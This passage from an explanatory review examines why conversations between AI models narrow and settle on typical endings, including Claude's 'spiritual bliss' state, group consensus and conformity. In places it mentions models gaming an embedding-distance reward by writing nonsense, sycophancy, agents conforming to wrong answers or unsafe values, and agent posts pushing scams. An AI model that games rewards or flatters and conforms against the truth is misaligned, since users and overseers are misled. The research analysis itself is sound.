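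A reader compressed the survey's transcripts with software that shortens repeated passages. Files from six mixed pairs shrank by a factor of three to four, while nearly all the self-conversation files shrank by a factor of more than nine. This suggests that mixed conversations are less repetitive. However, a self-conversation file could contain several conversations, and if the mixed-pair files contained fewer, they would have compressed less even if the conversations were just as repetitive.

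### Stances settle at different levels

The models' opinions changed differently from their style. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), taking the whole conversation into account. A second questionnaire, which asked how correct each statement was instead of what the model thought, gave very similar results.

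When copies of a model talked without assigned sides, their average stance settled at a level that depended on the model. Grok stayed on the supportive side, while Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. The models did not simply grow more extreme, which is evidence against the idea that a model talking with itself always amplifies its initial opinion, at least over 20 turns.

When models were assigned sides and given a different partner, they followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral answers from either side. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Its supporters and opponents came to write similarly but still disagreed.

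The average levels don't amount to a political outlook, because they combine support for things as different as the death penalty, school uniforms and electric vehicles. They are also self-reports, and a model that has just argued for a position may keep endorsing it for consistency, regardless of what it would do if it had to choose.

### Whether the endpoints are attractors

If a model has one attractor for all these debates, its conversations on different topics should grow more alike. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics fell for three of the eight models, by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen. It grew for the other five, with increases ranging from 31% for GPT-4.1 nano to 159% for Opus 4.5.

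This comparison may be too strict. The spread at the first turn is identical for six of the eight models, which suggests that it measures the opening message they all received. In the published example, this message is short and neutral. The models' own replies would probably vary more than such messages, even if the conversations were converging in later turns. Comparing turn 5 with turn 20 would avoid the problem.

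It is also unclear whether the debates had settled by turn 20. Successive turns became more similar in wording, especially with the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but not in meaning, and the conversations were still moving away from their original topics. In Anthropic's experiment, most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 had reached the spiritual stage by turn 30, so a limit of 20 turns could have missed it in some of them. Technical errors also spoiled the late turns of a Qwen debate that Ko and Geiping had selected as an example. If such errors affected other runs too, Qwen's endpoints are unreliable.

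"Typical ending" is therefore a safer description than "attractor" for most of these models. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are the best candidates for the stronger term, because their debates on different topics clearly grew more alike.

The mixed debates don't show whether a model would return to its usual ending after a disturbance, because the partner influences it at every turn. Researchers could test this by pairing a model with a different one for ten turns, replacing the partner with a copy of the model, and letting the conversation run for much longer.

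## Groups of models over hundreds of rounds

When several models talk for hundreds of rounds with no task, the conversation soon stops moving to new subjects, although new words keep appearing. Groups that discuss a specific question usually move toward agreement. The answer they agree on can differ from what each member would choose alone, so a group's end state is an unreliable guide to the underlying model's preferences.

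### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds. The prompt gave each copy a name and told it that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do anything it wanted, alone or with others. The copies spoke in random order each round. Each could read the most recent rounds, and software added relevant passages from its older exchanges. Nothing else entered the conversation. The researchers did three runs with each of two recent models (Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three older ones (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini).

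The researchers divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding. They measured each block's distance from the first block, from the block just before it, and from the same block in other runs of that model. This distance depends on the angle between two embeddings and is 0 when they point in the same direction. The researchers also counted how many different words had appeared so far.

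The vocabulary grew throughout, but in the last 500 rounds the average distance from the first block was only 0.192 and rose by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from no change. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, a narrowing of the meanings that interacting models express while their weights stay fixed. To check that the distances reflected meaning, they had two other models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as the distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

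Vocabulary grew while meaning stayed static, but many long texts on a single subject would show the same pattern. The word count is cumulative, so it can never fall. After 500 rounds, the average run had used 3,572 different words, close to the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with the same frequencies.

### Settling in different places

A conversation can stay a steady distance from its start while still moving around within a wide area, so Kong and colleagues used two other measures to test for narrowing. First, they drew ten random snippets of 16 tokens from the same part of a run and calculated the effective number of distinct meanings, which is 1 if all the snippets mean the same and 10 if they are unrelated. This number fell only slightly, from 7.2 in the first third of the runs to 7.0 in the last third. They also used software that sorts words into 20 topics according to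 which words occur together. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. This decline in topics appeared in all 60 versions of the analysis that they tried, so it is the best evidence that the conversations narrowed over time.

Separate conversations ended in different places, though. At a temperature of zero, little differed between runs except the agents' names and the speaking order. Even so, Phi-4's runs were 0.45 apart on average, while each run was on average only 0.15 from its own start. For GPT-4-mini, the figures were 0.27 and 0.11. A conversation seems to stay near where its opening rounds took it. In the terms of the first section, these conversations settle but do not clearly converge.

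The models also remained easy to tell apart. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on shorter runs and applied it to the long ones. The average probability it gave the correct model ranged from 0.72 (GPT-4-mini) to 0.99 (Claude Sonnet 5), compared with 0.20 by chance. Debates between two models also ended differently depending on the model.

Kong and colleagues did find some directional changes when they compared the first 30 rounds with the last 30 for four models. All four moved from making statements toward asking questions. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached in tone, while the other three became warmer. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna shifted toward collectivist language, and GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 shifted toward individualist language. These are shifts in embeddings, so they don't show that any model would make different choices.

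Kong and colleagues also tried to forecast how far from its start a conversation would settle. They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off to the first 50 rounds, and extended it to the late rounds. The forecasts missed by 0.060 on average. The late distances had a standard deviation of only 0.056, so always guessing the overall average of 0.192 would have done about as well, though that requires knowing the average in advance and the curve does not. The result is still little evidence that early rounds can be used to predict which conversations will end further from their start.

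### Comparison with people on Reddit

For a human comparison, Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. They gave each question to groups of three copies, using four models, and compared 20,000 tokens of each conversation with 20,000 tokens of human comments on the same question. They measured how far each 200-token passage was from the first. The average was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four, had the lowest figure, 0.282. (These distances exceed 0.192 partly because short passages vary more than blocks of ten rounds.)

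The difference in variety was larger. Among 20 neighbouring passages of 100 tokens, the effective number of distinct meanings was about 11 for people and 5 for models. Most of this gap was already there in the first 6,000 tokens. Over the rest of the conversation, variety rose slightly for people and fell slightly for models.

Human conversations also level off. In a larger sample of 2,000 Reddit threads, the average distance from the first comment was 0.690 for the second comment and 0.748 for the 92nd. In the models' conversations without a topic, it rose from 0.283 to 0.458 over the same span. People moved much further from the opening message than the models did, but almost all of that distance was already there at the second comment.

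A Reddit thread is also an odd comparison for a closed conversation. New people keep arriving, they answer from their own lives, and many don't reply to the comment before theirs. Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, which reduced the difference in distance only from 0.140 to 0.126. But this doesn't account for what each person brings to the thread, which matters more than how many people there are. Three copies of a model have identical training and have read the same messages. Three people shut in a room for weeks without news would be a fairer comparison, and they might also run out of things to talk about.

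### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of changes to the set-up, usually with three runs of 200 rounds for each model. None reliably broadened the conversation while keeping it coherent.

Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words at temperature 2 as at temperature 0, but the embedding distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At temperature 2, the models wrote a jumble of word fragments in several languages. The opening block was also a jumble, and two jumbles probably have similar embeddings, so we can't infer much from the low distance about how randomness affects a coherent conversation. Conversations generally moved furthest from their start at moderate temperatures.

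Longer messages and a different way of selecting memories made no reliable difference. Neither did new prompts, including one that banned topics from earlier rounds and one that gave the copies detailed biographies of three scholars. Switching off long-term memory made GPT-4-mini's conversations move less. When Llama-3-8B was made to avoid tokens that would bring a message close to recent ones, its average distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110.

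One prompt gave the copies a research brainstorm to carry out, with an explorer, a critic and a third participant responsible for keeping the ideas separate. This didn't consistently help either, which partly answers the objection that the copies had nothing to do. But the participants had nothing to look up and no experiments to run, so the study doesn't show what happens when a task keeps supplying new facts.

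Mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group did not prevent the narrowing. It also occurred in two "uncensored" models, which hobbyists had trained further to refuse fewer requests. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training is not the main cause. The result doesn't rule out post-training in general, because these models had been through plenty of it. A test of base models would be more informative.

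Another possible cause was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The researchers altered Llama-3-8B's internal activity as it ran, which cut its preference for answers that matched a user's views by 58%, but the conversations narrowed as before. The alteration was crude. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the altered model began its answer with "No" and then called the sum a mathematical fact. The result suggests that sycophancy is not the main reason for the narrowing, at least in this one small model.

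The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen-7B for messages unlike its recent ones, its earliest ones and those of the other copies. Separate runs ended further apart, but only because each produced a different kind of nonsense. One run mostly repeated "next step" in Chinese and English. The reward measured distance between embeddings, and writing nonsense was an easy way to increase that distance.

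In another test, software inserted unrelated passages into GPT-4-mini's prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation shifted each time but did not keep moving away, and its average distance from the start was 0.203. This is the closest the study comes to testing stability. However, the passages never entered the stored memory, which still held the old conversation, so a model that tends to continue whatever is in its context would return to the old subject for that reason alone. Adding the passages to the memory as well would be a harder test.

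The pattern also appeared in two other programs for running groups of agents, and with one to ten copies. When a single copy responded only to its own earlier text, its movement away from the start slowed in the same way and its vocabulary stayed small, so the narrowing doesn't require a partner.

The study had only three runs per model in each condition and used a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so it could easily have missed modest improvements. Its results justify doubt about simple remedies, but they don't rule out all remedies.

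### Opinions under social pressure

A group's movement is easier to measure when the group has a question to settle. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents running on the same small model. Each group spent eight rounds on one question with two possible answers, drawn from 40 mathematics problems and 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For mathematics, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem, and for politics, each had a profile based on a real person.

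A network determined which agents could exchange messages and whether each pair was friendly or unfriendly. In each round, every agent read the latest messages from its connections, sorted into friendly and unfriendly, then voted and sent a short message with one reason. It could not see older messages. An agent's opinion was the average of five samples of its vote, so it could range from −1 to 1.

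They described each group by its net opinion, which is the average of the agents' opinions, and its conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents are at 1 and half are at −1, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, and the group is polarized. If half are at 0.2 and half are at −0.2, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 0.04, and the group is indifferent. If all are at 1, both numbers are 1, and the group has reached consensus.

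Conviction rose over the rounds for every model and both kinds of question. Indifference became rarer and consensus more common. El and colleagues set the boundaries between the three categories so that each contained about the same number of observations, so the overall share of polarized groups means little and the trend over time is more informative.

To explain the trend, they adapted a model from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours. An agent's next vote depends on a total, *h*, made up of the agent's own leaning and the opinions of its neighbours, where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree. Each neighbour's opinion counts with a weight that depends on whether the neighbour is friendly. The probability that the agent votes to agree is

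1 / (1 + e^(−*h*))

Suppose a friendly neighbour has a weight of 1, an unfriendly one has a weight of 0.2, and the agent's own leaning is −0.5. If two friendly neighbours agree with the statement and an unfriendly one disagrees, *h* is 1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the agent agrees with a probability of 79%. If all three neighbours disagree, *h* is −2.7 and the probability falls to 6%. El and colleagues call the unresolved disagreement in a group its social pressure, and groups under this rule tend to move toward states with less of it.

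The weights estimated from the simulated votes were between 0.99 and 3.03 for friendly neighbours and between −0.47 and 0.73 for unfriendly ones. The weight for unfriendly neighbours was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, which means agents moved slightly toward neighbours that the prompt described as unfriendly. Only GPT-4o-mini, on political statements, clearly moved away from them. Two camps stay split only if they repel each other or their members have strong leanings of their own, so most of the pressure was toward agreement. The estimated randomness was also low enough for a small majority to grow.

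*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) supports this with a different set-up. Agents with strong opinions did not move further away from a hostile neighbour's view in any of the five models tested. In a network of two communities that began with opposite views, ordinary agents closed about half of the gap, while agents prompted to favour evidence for what they already believed (confirmation bias) hardly moved. Claude agents kept a wide range of opinions when they were linked in a sparse ring, but ended up with nearly the same opinion when every agent was connected to every other. Lasting disagreement between models therefore seems to depend on instructions, assigned characters or limited contact.

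### How well the rule predicts

El and colleagues' model predicted each round's votes from the previous round's with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure that gives changed and unchanged votes equal weight and scores guessing at 50%. From the starting votes alone, it predicted later rounds with 61% to 77% accuracy. For a group of 64 agents split between two recent language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, it predicted votes on political statements with 70% accuracy, also from only the starting votes.

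Including the details of the network didn't always improve predictions much. For Gemma's mathematics groups, predictions from the starting votes were 68.5% accurate with those details and 67.3% accurate with a simpler rule in which every agent moves toward the whole group's average.

When El and colleagues reran groups with the same members, question and network, the outcomes often fell into different categories. The end state therefore depends partly on chance, as it would if a group had more than one attractor.

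### Mathematics improves and politics drifts

On mathematics problems, majorities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse with all four language models. The fitted weights may explain this. Among GPT-4o-mini agents, a friendly neighbour had a weight of 3.22 if its answer was right and 2.91 if it was wrong. Correct agents may have sent better reasons, but the fitted model leaves out the content of the messages, so it can't confirm this.

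On political statements, group opinion drifted to the right with three of the four models. El and colleagues suggest that interaction can amplify biases already present in a model. They found that majorities switched from left to right more often than from right to left, but this alone could happen without a pull to the right. If 80 groups start with a left-wing majority and 20 with a right-wing one, and each has a 10% chance of switching, then on average eight will move right and two will move left. Comparing the rate of switching among groups that began on each side would show whether there was a pull to the right.

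The wording of the statements may also contribute to the apparent drift to the right. If agents become more willing to agree with any statement as they talk, and more of the 20 statements express right-wing views than left-wing ones, their answers will seem to move right. Presenting each statement in both a positive and a negative form would control for this. Until someone does that, the gains in mathematics are the stronger result, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

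### Agreement about nothing in particular

In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, up to 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options. Nobody told the agents to cooperate or rewarded them for agreeing, yet groups of the most capable models could settle on the same option, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

The agents reach agreement because they tend to follow the majority. This tendency weakens as the group grows, so each model has a critical group size beyond which its agents fail to reach agreement. For advanced models, this size is above 1,000 agents.

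Such a group has two attractors, one for each option, and early chance differences can decide which one it reaches. An observer who saw all 1,000 agents choose the same option might infer a strong preference where none exists. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two later preprints suggest the same tendency can make models adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. El and colleagues' mathematics results are more encouraging, perhaps because their agents exchanged reasons as well as votes.

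An earlier experiment did reward agreement. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game, which psychologists had already tried with people. Agents pick a name from a list and, according to The Independent, are rewarded if they pick the same one. Whole populations came to share a single name without central coordination.

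Ashery and colleagues also found that a population could strongly favour one name even when its members showed no bias individually. This is possible if a bias appears only during play. For example, an agent might choose evenly between two names at first but give up one of them more readily after a failed match. Tests of a single agent with no history would not reveal this bias, and repeated play would magnify it.

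The size of a group can reverse the preference its members show individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) identifies group size as a key influence on what a population does. In one test, which used the words "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more settled on "gay", according to *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, from City St George's. Chance played a larger part in small groups, but the outcome became nearly certain above a critical size.

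This reversal is a good reason not to infer a model's values from the end state of a group, since only the number of agents changed and their training stayed the same. However, the agents were choosing between two words, and a preference with more at stake might be harder to overturn.

### Dialects and social networks

Outside these experiments, agents in a simulated city tended to adopt their own slang and jargon, according to *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026), a comment on a report from Northeastern University. One Anthropic agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The tendency was weaker in groups that mixed agents from different models. Kong and colleagues found that mixing models didn't broaden the range of meanings, but both findings can be true, because a mixed group could use less slang and still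 keep to a few subjects.

Coding agents such as Claude Code also have a recognisable style, nicknamed "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes it as very concise and full of technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on", which make it hard for newcomers to read. The style could come from the training that every copy shares rather than from a loop. If interaction matters, the style should grow stronger over a long session, and one could test this by comparing an agent's first messages with those it writes hours later.

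Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a much larger but messier example. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) lists some prominent posts from 1 February 2026. One suggested that agents should relate to Claude as though it were a god, and another described how it feels to switch underlying models. Others discussed security flaws, promoted cryptocurrency scams, or analysed what the site's ten most popular posts had in common.

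Religion and identity also came up when copies of Claude talked to each other, but one reader's impression from one day is weak evidence of the same attractor here. The scams and security warnings suggest that outside concerns were shaping the conversation. A few unusual posts can also get most of the attention even if agents seldom write about such things, which would be selection in Sperber's sense, not attraction. A random sample of posts over several months would show which topics recur, and following individual agents would show whether they drift toward those topics or start with them.

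## Why conversations settle where they do

An explanation of these endings has to cover both why conversations lose variety and why a given model ends on a given theme. Most of the proposed explanations began as blog posts or remarks about Claude Opus 4's spiritual ending. Researchers have tested few of them directly, but the predictions of each can be compared with existing results. On present evidence, copying from the context probably causes much of the loss of variety, while training and the format of the conversation together determine the theme.

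### Copying from the context

A phrase already in a model's context is usually more likely to appear again, and each repetition raises the probability further. In a self-conversation, each speaker can copy from both sides of the transcript.

Researchers have traced some of the copying to induction heads, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are components that fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds earlier places where the current token appeared and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "stillness" followed "perfect" earlier in the conversation, an induction head makes "stillness" more likely after the next "perfect".

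Kong and colleagues tracked the attention heads of Llama-3-8B while copies of the model talked to each other. Some heads grew more active over the conversation, and a disproportionate number of these were induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier sequences. In 759 cases of this kind of copying, the earlier sequence scored an average of 3.92 logits higher than comparable sequences. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a gap of 3.92 makes one continuation about 50 times as likely as another. The copied sequence was the model's top choice in 61% of cases.

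This shows that copying happens, but not that it causes the narrowing. Induction heads would also have more to copy if a conversation became repetitive for some other reason, and none of the study's 13 interventions switched these heads off. Kong and colleagues also found that words used rarely early in a conversation mostly disappeared later, while common words survived. That is weak evidence, because a rare word is likely to be missing from any later stretch of text.

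Other experiments changed the context or the network. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models repeated it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes switching off neurons that are active during repetition. Switching them off in the network's middle layers reduced repetition and only slightly weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Switching them off in the last layers also reduced repetition but badly damaged that ability. Copying is therefore partly useful, which may be why it is hard to remove.

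A model may also repeat itself because it can't identify the right next step. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. Suppose that in the training examples, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, at 14% each. Restating the fact is then the most likely single step, and at a low temperature the model keeps picking it. The probability it assigns to continuing the repetition also rises as it repeats.

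At temperature zero, a small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

A similar choice arises in a conversation with no task. The model can raise any of thousands of new subjects, each unlikely on its own, or give the one obvious reply to a message of thanks. The comparison works best at low temperatures. At higher temperatures, the combined probability of all the new subjects also matters, and Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared.

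If copying causes the narrowing, the narrowing should occur even without a partner and persist despite most changes to a model's character. Kong and colleagues observed both in their experiments, where reduced sycophancy and weaker safety training made no difference. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that one kind of loop, involving numbers, occurred in both base models and models trained to follow instructions.

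But copying alone should keep a conversation near its opening subject, so it can't explain why a plan for a secret network of servers ended with a title of the Buddha. In the interview in Asterisk, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes trying to steer conversations toward the apocalyptic prophecy that some online experimenters had obtained from Claude. Bowman got almost none of it, while the spiritual ending "was just showing up everywhere". Something other than the context must have favoured that theme.

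### A slight lean that builds up

The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that Claude leans slightly toward spiritual subjects. In his account, the lean is too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds with each reply when nothing else directs the conversation.

Alexander compares these conversations to a loop of generated pictures. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT a well-known photograph and asked it hundreds of times to show the same scene five seconds later. The people in it eventually became grotesque caricatures of Black people. The same thing happened when users asked for an identical copy. Alexander guesses that the image generator has a slight bias toward showing a diverse range of people, which the company may have added on purpose or the model may have picked up from its training data. The bias accumulates because each new picture starts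 from the last one.

A simple formula shows what this account requires. Let *w* be the warmth of one message, *r* the share of that warmth that the reply returns, and *b* the lean that the speaker adds:

next *w* = *r* × *w* + *b*

This has the same form as the line fitted to transmission chains, so if *r* is below 1, the conversation's warmth settles at *b*/(1 − *r*). With a lean of *b* = 0.05 and half of the warmth returned (*r* = 0.5), it settles at 0.1, which would be hard to notice. With the same lean and 95% returned, it settles at 1.0. Without a lean, the warmth fades to zero. The account therefore requires both a lean and speakers who closely mirror each other. Copying from the context is one possible cause of such mirroring.

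Alexander argues that Claude has this lean because models imitate kinds of people rather than isolated traits. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and a person with those traits might well be "kind of a hippie". Similarly, Claude says it has no gender but leans toward female when pressed, perhaps because people stereotype helpful assistants as women.

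Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right, and guesses that fine-tuning teaches models to make conversations warmer, more curious and more open-hearted. If a model does this 50 times in a row, the result is mantras and spiral emoji. Kyle Fish, also of Anthropic, expected two copies to go to some extreme but was surprised that it was nearly always this one. Fish suggests that models may have other tendencies too, and that this one is slightly stronger. A small difference could be enough to produce this result, because it compounds. If warmth grew by 10% per turn and playfulness by 5%, and both started at the same level, warmth would be about ten times as strong as playfulness after 50 turns.

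The interviewer Clara Collier objected that if each copy exaggerates what the other says, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it winds down into near-silence. The formula can't produce this ending either, because warmth that starts low can only rise or level off. Fish agreed that a simple extrapolation fails, since the conversations pass from philosophy to mania to calm. The lean may explain the direction of the early drift, but it doesn't explain the ending.

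The lean was also more than slight in some settings. Opus 4 asked about consciousness in its first message to another copy, before any feedback could have built up. Alexander's account fits the later spiritual stage better than it fits this immediate choice of subject.

Repeated feedback also doesn't always strengthen a tendency. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and then repeatedly trained them on their own output. With two of the three training methods, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. According to an online summary of the study, one of the seven traits was a mystical, effusive manner that the researchers called "bliss". This training changes the model's weights, which a conversation does not, so the result is only weak evidence about conversations.

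A tendency need not be a preference either. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a good reason to doubt that models reach this state because they want to. If conversations followed Claude's preferences, two copies should spend their time on the tasks it most often chooses in tests, such as designing a cheap water filter for disaster areas.

### An assistant with nobody to assist

In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that developers never fully defined the assistant character they train models to play. In post-training, developers train the model to write as a helpful and harmless AI assistant, but they leave most of the character undefined. The model fills in the rest from its training data, including science fiction and what people have written about chatbots.

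The essay's argument can also apply to self-conversations. In ordinary use, the user supplies a subject and a purpose, so the gaps in the assistant character seldom matter. When two assistants talk with no user, each has to produce what the character would say if it were free to say anything. Texts about AI suggest that it would wonder whether it is conscious.

This explains the immediate turn to consciousness better than a bias that grows slowly does. If it is right, giving the model another role should also change the subject. The February 2026 survey of many models, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, tested this by having one copy play a user. Two copies of Grok began with a spreadsheet problem and moved on to fantasy football, video games and beer, using more and more capital letters. Two copies of Claude ended with hearts and goodbyes, and the one playing the user described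 closing the laptop. The new role changed what they talked about but did not prevent the escalation or the long farewell.

The account's weakness is that it could fit almost any theme. Copies of GPT-5.2 have no user either, and they write project plans, while Claude turns to introspection. The lack of a user could explain both behaviors, but we couldn't use it to predict which model would do which.

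Readers of the essay also disagreed about how much pretraining matters. One argued that post-training overwhelms what the model learned in pretraining. Another replied that many characters could give the same answers during post-training, so pretraining may determine which of them the model becomes. The second point seems especially relevant to self-conversations, which differ from the exchanges with users that post-training mostly covers.

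Bowman adds that what models have learned about language models increasingly influences how they behave. Anthropic's 2025 report on the spiritual ending may be in the training data of newer models, which could then produce the ending partly because that data describes AI models doing so. One could test this by comparing models trained only on data from before the report with models whose training data extends past it.

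### Agreement

Two agreeable speakers might narrow a conversation because neither objects. Each endorses the other's last idea and restates it a little more strongly. In the formula, agreement brings *r* closer to 1. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that this might lead to spirituality in particular because each speaker drops whatever the other could dispute, and claims like "everything is one" are hard to dispute.

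*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes a conversation between two different models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. They discussed consciousness in increasingly ornate language, with phrases such as "cosmic comedy", and never changed direction. According to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Fish, the spiritual ending appeared even in conversations that began as adversarial, although the two sides may have become agreeable later.

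Kong and colleagues' test with reduced sycophancy is evidence against agreement as the main cause of the narrowing. The February survey also describes a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that began critically, with one accusing the other of using modesty to deflect questions, but still ended in blank messages. But the accused copy conceded several points at once, so criticism of a partner can occur alongside a strong tendency to agree.

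The source of the agreeableness is unclear. In the discussion under *the void*, nostalgebraist cites research in which sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning and increased little during it. Another commenter replies that developers have since trained models harder on user approval, and that this caused a well-known case of extreme flattery at OpenAI. If both are right, post-training may play a different role in newer models than in older ones.

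### Turns that demand an answer

The format could explain the winding down that puzzled Collier. According to Bowman, the copies discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, begin to thank each other, and only then move into the spiritual state. Two people would leave at the stopping point, but the software keeps prompting the copies to reply, so they first thank each other more elaborately and then write less and less.

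Opus 4's early exits and the long farewells of models from other companies both fit this view. In the survey's Opus 4.5 conversation, the two copies exchanged blank messages until one pointed out that this was the loop "in its final form". The other agreed, and they said goodbye again.

Readers of the survey wondered what two people in isolation tanks would do if they could only talk to each other by radio. One reader suggested that they would keep changing the subject as they got hungry, thirsty or tired. Two copies of a model have no such interruptions unless someone adds them.

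The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 keeps refining its plans without winding down. It also can't explain the spiritual theme, because Opus 4.5 wrote spiritual text in nearly all of Korpman's monologues, where it had no partner to thank or say goodbye to.

### Whether predictable text becomes spiritual

Another proposal is that silence is the natural end of the process and spiritual language is a stage on the way. It relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 93% and the other seven 1% each, it is about 0.56 bits. As two copies come to agree and repeat themselves, each message becomes easier to predict. The most predictable conversation is a fixed phrase or silence. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* makes a similar suggestion about simplicity, since a statement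 like "form is emptiness" leaves little to add.

Falling entropy is plausible, because models' paraphrases also became more predictable over successive rounds. But it doesn't follow from the way models learn, although some people say it does. Pretraining trains a model to assign accurate probabilities to human text. If people's next words are unpredictable, an accurate model gives many words a substantial probability, and its output at a temperature of 1 is equally varied.

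Even if entropy does fall, that doesn't explain why Claude's conversations turned spiritual, because a conversation can become predictable in many other ways. Two copies of GPT-5.2 repeated that climbing grades are local, and an early version of OLMo repeated offers of help word for word. The explanation for Claude's spiritual language still has to come from its training or the prompt. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities could test the rest of the proposal by plotting the entropy of each turn. If entropy rose during the burst of Sanskrit and emoji, the idea of a steady fall toward silence would be wrong.

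### How far training selects the theme

If copying narrows every conversation and post-training selects the theme, the theme should differ between models and change when developers retrain them. Ko and Geiping found different typical endings for several models, and the main subject of Claude's self-conversations changed greatly between versions. But Bowman warns against reading much into comparisons between versions. Claude models differ in pretraining, pretraining data and fine-tuning, and any of these could change the theme.

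*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found the spiritual ending in models from several companies. Each of seven models held five 60-message conversations with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

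Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from a particular model or prompt. Their results don't support this well, because every conversation opened with "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt, and three of the seven models mostly avoided the state in the same format. The results show that Anthropic's character training can't be the only source of the theme. Similar training data, similar assistant training or the shared prompt could all explain why four developers' models ended their conversations similarly.

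The scoring may have made the endings look more alike than they were. A language model sorted each conversation into six phases, and the last two counted as spiritual. One of those two, "symbolic compression", might include ordinary goodbyes that had shrunk to emoji. That could explain why Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual state in this study when Anthropic found no spiritual endings for the same model.

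The most informative evidence so far comes from the February survey, which ran the same self-conversations on OLMo at successive checkpoints, or saved stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the copies exchanged empty assistant phrases. At one checkpoint, all five conversations ended up repeating the same text exactly. After the next stage, which trained the model to favour the better of two answers, the conversations included programming tutorials and a fantasy story. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become meditative, with lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

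Post-training therefore seems able to create a meditative theme that was not dominant before. But five conversations per checkpoint is a very small sample. If one of the five at an earlier checkpoint had also been meditative, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The released model also had no typical ending, so the theme may not have lasted.

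Post-training also changed how much the model repeated itself. In the compression test by a reader of the survey, files from the supervised stage of a related model, OLMo 3 Think, shrank by a factor of 17 to 54, compared with about 16 after the next stage and 15 to 17 during and after reinforcement learning. The measure is noisy: four files from a single checkpoint ranged from 17 to 54. Even so, post-training can affect more than the theme of a conversation. It can also make a model more or less prone to repetition, so the narrowing can't be attributed to copying alone.

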